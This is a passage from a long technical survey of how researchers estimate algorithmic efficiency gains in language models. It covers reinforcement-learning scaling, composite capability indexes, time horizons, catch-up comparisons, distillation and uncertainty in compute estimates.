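These curves extrapolate less reliably than scaling laws for loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the levelling-off appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets, so many studies fit a straight line against log compute instead. In its tests, both kinds of curve predicted mathematics scores well at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but predictions for coding and planning were more erratic.

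Pretraining loss can nevertheless help predict how well reinforcement learning will work. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. At equal reinforcement-learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The team found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

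So an efficiency gain in pretraining can persist through post-training, and may even grow. But this relationship held among models with the same kind of pretraining data and the same post-training recipe. It cannot show how much a better recipe would add, which the estimates for reasoning models are meant to measure.

In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved on the first try, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 tries. More pretraining was often the better use of compute for improving the 16-try result. Reinforcement learning made some rare correct moves common, but on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong ones.

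### Faster progress since reasoning models

If post-training became a major source of progress around 2024, capability measures should have started improving faster around then, even where loss did not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a single straight line to curves that rise towards infinity, and compared how well they predicted later models' scores, mainly over the following six months.

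Progress had accelerated on three of the four:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose pace, by Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, nearly doubled after April 2024
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks

Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions across these measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact speed-up is uncertain.

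A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which was built from WeirdML V2. In this benchmark, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

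The timing of the speedup is consistent with reasoning models being the cause, but it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, because developers increased both within a few months. The study also did not hold training compute fixed, so a doubled pace on these measures does not mean that the yearly efficiency gain doubled. By contrast, the loss of OpenAI's base models did not begin to fall faster until February 2026, well after its reasoning models had begun to pull ahead.

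## Rates measured by composite capability scores

Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short for studying long-run trends. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to. Composite scores combine such tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models released years apart.

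### Joining the tests

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues assume that the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the standard S-curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A steep slope means that scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability. In the current Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, WeirdML and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

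Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. A small invented example shows how this places models that never took the same test:

| Model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Y | 82% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Z | not tested | 82% | 2.5 |

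If A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's capability is the log-odds of its score on A, which is 0.5 for X and 1.5 for Y. Their scores on B have log-odds of −2.5 and −0.5. One unit of capability therefore raises the log-odds on B by 2, so B has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.75. Z's log-odds on B are 1.5, so its capability is 1.75 + 1.5/2, or 2.5.

Such a link can depend heavily on a single score. If X, the weakest model, had scored 12% on B instead of 8%, B's slope would be 1.5 and Z's capability would be 2.8, widening the gap between the two strongest models by a third.

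The real fit spreads errors like this over 1,324 scores, but that is only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They mostly used data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse.

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points.

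Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### From capability to compute

Part of that yearly rise came from larger training budgets. To separate it from better methods, Ho and colleagues use their linear model, C = k log F + b, where F is training compute. They proceed as follows:

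1. They take families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and plot capability against log compute. The slope is k.
2. They subtract k log F from each model's capability, which leaves b, the quality of its methods and data.
3. They fit a line to b over time for models at the frontier of capability. Its slope is Δb per year.
4. They calculate the yearly efficiency gain, exp(Δb/k).

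Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data. Their average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Δb was 0.297, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6.

The result depends heavily on k. If frontier capability rises by c units a year while training compute grows by a factor of G, then Δb is c − k ln G, and the yearly gain becomes

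exp(c/k) / G

With c at 0.55 and G at 4.5, a typical estimate for frontier models, this formula comes close to the published rates:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Rate from the formula | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5× | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.7× | 5× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 20× |

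Almost the whole spread, from 2.7 to 20, therefore comes from the estimated return to compute. The confidence intervals for individual families reach from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but found no strong reason to exclude it.

### Other estimates from the same scores

Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation in several other ways, starting each time from the same kind of capability scores:

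| Method | Less compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models pooled, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models pooled, models with the best methods | 3.5× | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Main method with distilled models included | 5× | 3 to 20 across families |
| Main method | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| Main method, models with the best methods | 9× | 3 to 40 |
| Direct observation | 10× | 2 to 400 |
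| Ordinary least squares | 20× | 7 to 40 |

Pooling fits one line through every model, whatever its training recipe. This provides far more data than three families do, but bigger models also tend to be newer, so some of the improvement from better methods is attributed to compute. That makes k too large and the yearly gain too small. Because of this bias, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the figures of 2.7 and 3.5 are more likely to be too low than too high.

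The rows for "models with the best methods" track the models with the highest b so far, not the highest capability, so a small laboratory with excellent methods and a modest budget can set a record. These rows measure how fast the best available methods improve, including methods not yet used in a very large run. They are also more sensitive to errors in estimated compute. Underestimating a model's compute by half makes its b 0.12 too high, which is about five months of progress at the main rate. Models with underestimated compute are the most likely to appear to set records.

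Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and barely changes the estimated rate. This is mildly surprising, since distilled models look more efficient than they are. But the main analysis could not completely exclude distilled models either, because laboratories seldom disclose distillation.

Ordinary least squares uses all the models to estimate the effects of compute and release date jointly. The yearly effect was 0.37 units, which at a rate of 20 implies a k of about 0.12. As with the fits to loss, compute and methods improved together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. Pooling and least squares, the two approaches that use every model, give rates that differ by a factor of seven.

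The rate can be estimated directly from observed models, without k. Ho and colleagues took ten capability ranges, each 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each range, and tracked how much less compute later models in the same range used. The yearly reduction factors were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. A range that wide defines "the same capability" only coarsely, since with k at 0.168, a model at the top represents six times as much effective compute as one at the bottom, or a full year of progress. The timing of releases adds more noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, per year.

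Ho and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, measuring how fast capability rose among models with nearly equal compute. The median increase was 0.4 units a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. At the main value of k, 0.4 units corresponds to a factor of 11, close to the median of 10 from the capability ranges.

Choices made after testing the models can move the central rate from 2.7 to 20 times per year. The main composite estimate, 6, is about twice the long-run estimate from loss by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Because that difference is well within the range that estimation choices produce, it is weak evidence that capability per unit of compute has improved faster than loss has. Other composite indexes have produced higher figures, such as the 16 to 60 times per year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

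### Task length as the measure of capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the index with METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. Their calculation has the same form as the one above, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability:

growth of ln(efficiency) = growth of ln(horizon) / slope − growth of ln(compute)

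The slope corresponds to k. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, inferring time horizons for most of them from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Efficiency grew by a factor of 3.5 per year (a continuous rate of 1.265), with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI rounds this to 3 times per year, with a range of 2 to 40. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because dividing by a smaller slope raises the yearly factor exponentially.

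The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 per year. Dividing this by the slope gives a growth rate of 2.6 for effective compute. The reported efficiency gain of 3.5 times per year then implies that training compute grew at a rate of about 1.35, or 3.9 times per year. If the horizon had doubled every four months, as it may have done since 2024, with the slope and the growth of compute unchanged, the efficiency gain would be 25 times per year. The estimate therefore depends as much on the period researchers choose as on the slope.

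The results, 3.5 and 6, are closer to each other than the inputs behind them are. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and that one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. With this conversion, their frontier trend corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four months, and their k to a slope of 0.62. They have faster growth in capability and a higher return to compute than Whitfill and colleagues, and the two differences largely cancel.

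Time horizons are easier to interpret than an index because they are measured in minutes of human work. The estimate also includes gains from post-training, which loss does not capture. However, the tasks are mainly about software, and Whitfill and colleagues themselves advise caution about applying a slope from two model families to the rest.

### One number for many abilities

Every estimate so far treats capability as a single quantity, and there is good evidence that this is roughly right for language models. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed that a handful of underlying components explain much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. As Ho and colleagues describe it, these components rise linearly with log compute within a model family. This supports the linear model for k, but it also means that capability has more than one dimension.

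Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied a similar analysis to nearly the same data as the Rosetta Stone paper and found that two components explained most of the variation. One matched general capability. He called the other "Claudiness" because it separated models that were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models. The errors of the single-number fit show the same pattern. The fit predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explains 81% of the variation on average.

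The approximation fails badly when humans are scored on the same scale as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the reverse. No single number can reproduce both orderings, so that version of the index uses four scores.

Composite scores complicate efficiency estimates because each ability may have its own k and Δb. If coding ability improved by 0.40 units a year with a k of 0.15, the compute needed for it would fall 14-fold each year. If factual knowledge improved by 0.15 units a year with a k of 0.20, the factor would be 2.1. A composite would give a factor between the two, depending on how many coding tests it contained. Such differences are likely, because newer models of a fixed size have gained little on factual recall.

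The choice of tests seems to matter less for overall rankings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with a composite built from different benchmarks. The two had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, and the frontier rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the first and 1.24 on the second. Even this 7% difference in growth would raise the estimated efficiency gain by about a quarter at the main k.

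### A scale with no natural unit

Unlike lengths, capability scores do not support ratios in any useful sense, so a score of 2 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that index values mean nothing in isolation, but describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that researchers have no measure on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that all existing measures may distort true capability in unknown ways.

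If the size of the unit varies along the capability scale, it becomes a problem, because Ho and colleagues measure k on one part of the scale and use it on another. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which lists index scores from around the end of 2025, none of the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models scores above 128, while the best models of 2025 scored between 147 and 154. Doubling every capability score would be harmless, because it would double both Δb and k. The unit also wouldn't matter if researchers could always find an old and a new model of equal capability, because any scale that ranked models correctly would identify the same pairs, and the ratio of their compute would be the efficiency gain.

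Suppose the same real improvement adds 20% more units among frontier models than among the Llama models. Frontier growth of 0.55 units then equals only 0.46 of the units used to measure k, and the yearly gain falls from 5.9 to 3.4.

Whether the unit varies in this way depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to score. Under the S-curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, under which going from 50% to 68% counts almost four times as much as going from 90% to 95%. Both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data do not show which spacing is right.

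The scale has shifted between versions. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of data, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion one. It scores 19.2 points higher in Epoch AI's table, or 8.3 points per unit of natural log compute. For Llama 3.1, a 51-fold increase in compute added 12.3 points, or 3.1 per unit. The earlier Rosetta Stone values, converted to index points, were 4.8 per unit for Llama 2 and 2.9 for Llama 3.1. Between versions, the return to compute rose by about 70% for Llama 2 but hardly changed for Llama 3.1, because the later version spreads weak models further apart.

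The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on which slope is used. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the Llama 2 slope gives an efficiency gain of 1.2 times per year, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives about 20 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a slope of 6.5 from Epoch AI's work, which would give 1.9 times.

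Small models also have very uncertain scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 115, with an interval from 94 to 121. That interval is more than twice as wide as the gap between the scores of the smallest and largest models in the family, so the family's slope could easily be much steeper than the one calculated from the central scores. Researchers can measure frontier models fairly precisely (GPT-5.1's interval was only about three points wide), but they need the smaller models to find k.

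### Straight lines and bent ones

The method also assumes that capability keeps rising linearly with log compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this for time horizons over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within groups, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the small models had far more data per parameter than the large ones. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount an optimally balanced run would need to reach the same loss. The share explained rose to 95%, and using a curve that bends downward raised it to 97%. If the bend is real, the return to compute is lower at the frontier than among the models used to measure it, so the true efficiency gain is higher than the calculated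 one. This error would be in the opposite direction to the one caused by a scale stretched at the top.

Better methods could also change the slope. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most important methods did, at least for loss. If so, k should rise from older families to newer ones, and a single value of Δb/k would describe progress at only one level of compute. Llama 3.1, the newest of the three families, instead has the lowest k. With so few models in each family, though, neither result is much evidence for or against the other.

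### Benchmarks chosen, added and aimed at

A composite score depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The frontier's yearly growth had a median of 0.54 units, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. If k stayed at 0.168, those limits would correspond to efficiency gains of about 3-fold and 10-fold per year.

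Developers may also train their models to do better on well-known benchmarks. To check for this, the researchers divided benchmarks released since 2024 into nine on which at least one leading laboratory had published a score and ten on which none had, and fitted capability separately to each group. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that laboratories report. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year of progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

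This is fair evidence against very large distortions from gaming, but not against moderate ones. A distortion of 0.12 units equals the effect of doubling compute at the main k, though it would change the yearly rate only if it grew over time. The check could not detect training that helps equally with both groups, such as practice with exam-style questions. It also left out older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice explained nearly all of the newer models' lead at equal compute.

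Composite scores also depend on how evaluators run the tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. A reasoning model is therefore scored on the answers that took the most inference compute, and an efficiency estimate based on the index attributes the resulting gain to better methods.

### The speed-up of 2024

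When Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to frontier capability, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the twofold threshold they set for detecting an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure detected one 38% of the time on average, so the break needs support from other evidence. METR's time horizon provides some, but Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024.

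The estimated break is a little early for reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first of them that September. This may be because the fit uses two joined lines, which cannot represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September could shift the estimated break to an earlier month.

A change in the tests could also have contributed. More than half of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper date from April 2024 or later, and many of them test coding, mathematics or long tasks on a computer. If newer models are especially good at those things, adding the tests gives their strengths more weight in the capability scale. The fit would also exaggerate progress if it underestimated the slopes of the new benchmarks. A slope that is a third too low makes every difference in capability measured on that benchmark 50% too large, and correcting this error requires models with informative scores on both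 old and new tests. Older models were tested on some of the new benchmarks, which limits the problem, but many of them score near zero and so provide little information about the slopes.

The index's list of tests keeps changing and now includes paid freelance work, writing software exploits and METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Agreement between the index and time horizons will therefore be weaker evidence of a trend than when the two were separate.

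If the speed-up is real, it raises the annual efficiency gain by much more than a factor of two. With k at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year throughout, a frontier rise of 0.352 units a year implies that efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year, while a rise of 0.689 units implies 13-fold growth. The higher figure is based on a value of k from models without reasoning training, and it includes the benefit of longer answers.

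## Comparing model generations by capability per unit of compute

Most of the rates so far depend on a curve fitted to many models, but researchers can also compare just two. They can take an old and a new model with about the same training compute and measure how much better the new one scores, though they still need a scaling curve to convert that gap into compute. Or they can take two models of about the same capability and divide the older one's compute by the newer one's. This gives the efficiency factor directly, but close matches are rare, and any error in either compute estimate changes the factor by the same proportion.

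### The same compute five years later

Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converts this gap into an annual efficiency gain using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. Over the 5.2 years between the two releases, that compounds to a total gain of about 37 to 4,300 times.

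The choice of curve can easily produce a range that wide. Understanding AI gives MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4, and gpt-oss-20b scores about 85%. By outside estimates, GPT-3 took roughly 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took 67 times as much as GPT-3. Here is what the same gap in scores is worth under three rough conversions:

| How accuracy is converted into compute | Total gain | Gain per year |
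|---|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 75 million× | 33× |
| Straight line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 58× | 2.2× |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4, allowing for GPT-4's better methods | 850× | 3.7× |

The line through GPT-2 and GPT-3 is useless because GPT-2 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and extra compute adds few points in that range. The line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 overstates the effect of compute because it attributes all of GPT-4's improvement to compute, although OpenAI also had almost three years to find better methods and data. The last row assumes that better methods and data multiplied efficiency by 2.69 per year, the long-run estimate from loss, so GPT-3's methods would have needed 16 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-4's score. This assumption makes the calculation partly circular, but the result shows that an uncorrected GPT curve can considerably understate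 the yearly gain.

About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 90% instead of 85%, the comparison would have depended mainly on how the curve levels off.

Matching training compute also doesn't control for other differences between models. gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-3 answered immediately. Newer models are also trained on more exam-style questions, so some of the apparent efficiency gain would probably disappear if GPT-3 had been trained on as many.

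### Short gaps between releases

Comparing two models of equal capability does not require fitting a curve, but it can produce more extreme errors. Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5, for example, gives a rate of 244 million times per year. Their compute differs by a factor of five over one month, and converting that to a yearly rate means raising it to the twelfth power, which also raises any error in the factor to the twelfth power. If GPT-5 had used two fifths of Grok 4's compute rather than one fifth, the yearly figure would be about 60,000.

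Better estimates of compute would not rescue this comparison, since the fivefold difference did not arise within that month. xAI and OpenAI had developed their methods separately for years, so the pair mostly measures the distance between two companies. Suppose that methods everywhere improve by a factor of r per year, and that one developer is d times less efficient than another at any given date. If the less efficient developer released the older model, a pair t years apart gives a yearly rate of

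r · d^(1/t)

and if it released the newer one, the rate is r / d^(1/t). With a true rate of 3 and a fivefold difference between developers, the measured rates are:

| Time between releases | Older model from the less efficient developer | Older model from the more efficient developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 730 million× | almost 0 |
| 6 months | 75× | 0.12× |
| 1 year | 15× | 0.6× |
| 3 years | 5.1× | 1.8× |
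| 5 years | 4.1× | 2.2× |

A rate below 1 means the newer model needed more compute than the older one. The difference between companies matters even after five years, which is a reason to prefer pairs from a single developer. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are such a pair, and they were released far enough apart for the yearly rate to be fairly stable. Epoch AI treats the absurd rates as outliers and uses the median of many comparisons, though it says these outliers reduce its trust in the method.

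### Catching up with earlier models

The best-known attempt to combine many equal-capability comparisons is by Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher concludes that the compute needed to match an earlier capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. He calls this "catch-up" progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, the extent to which improved methods raise the best capability anyone can reach.

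For capability, Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for compute, Epoch AI's estimates, leaving out the least certain ones. At each of 13 index scores, from 5 to 65, he listed the models that had reached that score with less compute than any model before them. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute by release date. These are the results for the nine scores to which he gave any weight in the average:

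| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Less compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |

The subjectively weighted average of the slopes is 57 times per year, which Scher rounds to 60. The median, which also includes the slopes for three higher scores with only two record-setting models each, is 16 times per year.

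The median is a better summary than the weighted average, which depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without that row, the average falls from 57 to about 25 times per year, and without the row for a score of 25 as well, it falls to 17, close to the median. All the record-setting models at 45 came out within seven months of one another. The first was xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the time between releases was too short for research to explain the difference.

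One critic objected that the results depended too heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The developers of both models are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute, so later models could match them with much less. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini, because a combined figure would not accurately describe either case.

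In reply, Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times per year, and the median stayed at 16. Llama 3.1 405B had set a record at only one score, 25, and was not the most influential model even there. Without Grok 3, the slope at a score of 45 was still more than 3,000 times per year. The critic conceded that his original claim was wrong, but still considered the drop in the average large for the removal of two models. He also thought such scattered results showed that the method was unreliable. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the rate at one score reached 2.65 × 10¹⁶ times per year.

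Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the future. Scher's overall estimate for the next year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year, but he expected this figure to overstate real progress, partly because later models are trained more on benchmark-like tasks and use more compute for each answer.

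A comparison within one company supports a rate well above 3 times per year. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that the newer model took a tenth of the compute, and it did better on most tests in its reasoning mode. A tenfold gain in that time is equivalent to 40 times per year. The base versions of the two models scored about the same, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain. But this is one pair of models over a short interval, and Qwen3's training data included a lot of synthetic text.

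Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress for reasons that have little to do with better algorithms. Followers know that a capability is achievable, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher's rates are therefore most useful for predicting how soon less wealthy developers will match today's models, and much less useful for predicting how fast the best models would improve if training budgets stopped growing.

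### Capability per parameter

The "densing law" of Xiao and colleagues, by which the parameters needed for a given score fall about 12-fold a year, also compares generations at equal capability. To convert it into a rate per FLOP, one has to know how much more text the newer models read. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates are related by

gain in training compute = gain in density / growth in training tokens

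Meta's training data grew about 7.6-fold per year between the first LLaMA models (February 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024). If the data for all the models behind the densing law had grown at that pace, a 12-fold yearly gain in density would be only a 1.6-fold gain in training compute efficiency. If the data had stayed the same size, the efficiency gain would be the full 12-fold. We can't tell from the law alone which case is closer to the truth.

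### Compute outside the training run

These comparisons all divide capability by the compute of a single training run, but some of the compute that makes a model good is used outside that run. Distillation is the clearest case. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

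But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If BERT's training is included, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and the gain disappears. However, developers can use one teacher for many students. If BERT's training compute is split among ten students, each student's share is 10%, which brings its total to 13% of BERT's compute and the gain to 7.7-fold. With a hundred students, the gain would be 25-fold.

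Synthetic data have a similar hidden cost. A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to write a token, while a model with n active parameters uses about 6n to train on one. If the writer is much larger than the student, producing the text can take more compute than learning from it. Suppose a student with 3 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote a fifth of them:

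- training the student: 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP
- writing the synthetic text: 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

The usual count includes only the first line, so it misses more than two thirds of the total. Including the compute used to train the teacher and generate discarded drafts would make the total larger still.

Whether to count this compute depends on the question. Scher includes distilled models, arguing that anyone catching up can normally use existing models as teachers. That is reasonable for a forecast of how capabilities will spread, though a leading company may restrict access to its models. The leading developers have no stronger model to learn from, so gains from distillation don't show how quickly they can advance.

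Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses distillation to explain why the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which match the quality that used to require a bigger model. If Byrnes is right, this decline is partly a result of the resources put into large models. The same reasoning applies to training compute, since a model trained with little compute may perform well because it was distilled from one trained with much more.

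Byrnes thinks the core learning methods have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the better division of compute between parameters and data. He also suspects that some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed, and problems connecting newly bought chips lower this to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, someone might credit a 1.5-fold gain to algorithms, even though the measured growth in compute already includes the extra operations. Byrnes thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have included gains of this kind in his guess of about a fourfold gain per year.

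Cost comparisons mix these things together even more. Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on CORE, the average used in *DataComp-LM*. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, which is roughly 600 times less. Byrnes offers a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
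| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Cheaper or better-used hardware does not reduce the number of operations, so on these guesses the saving in FLOP is 5 × 8, or 40-fold. That is a factor of 1.7 per year, compared with 2.5 per year in dollars. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the saving in FLOP comes from data, which is unsurprising for a test of reasoning and knowledge.

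### Errors in compute estimates

Outsiders usually have to guess a closed model's training compute. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he considers training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

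The statement gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for any of them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes post-training. The total evidently doesn't cover everything that goes into a model, since Kaplan added that developers still need vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

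A reply to backslashN by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of closed models from public information, shows how such guesses can go wrong. He had thought that Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each. After the announcement, he revised this to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. With r tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens is rN, so training compute is

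C ≈ 6 · r · N²

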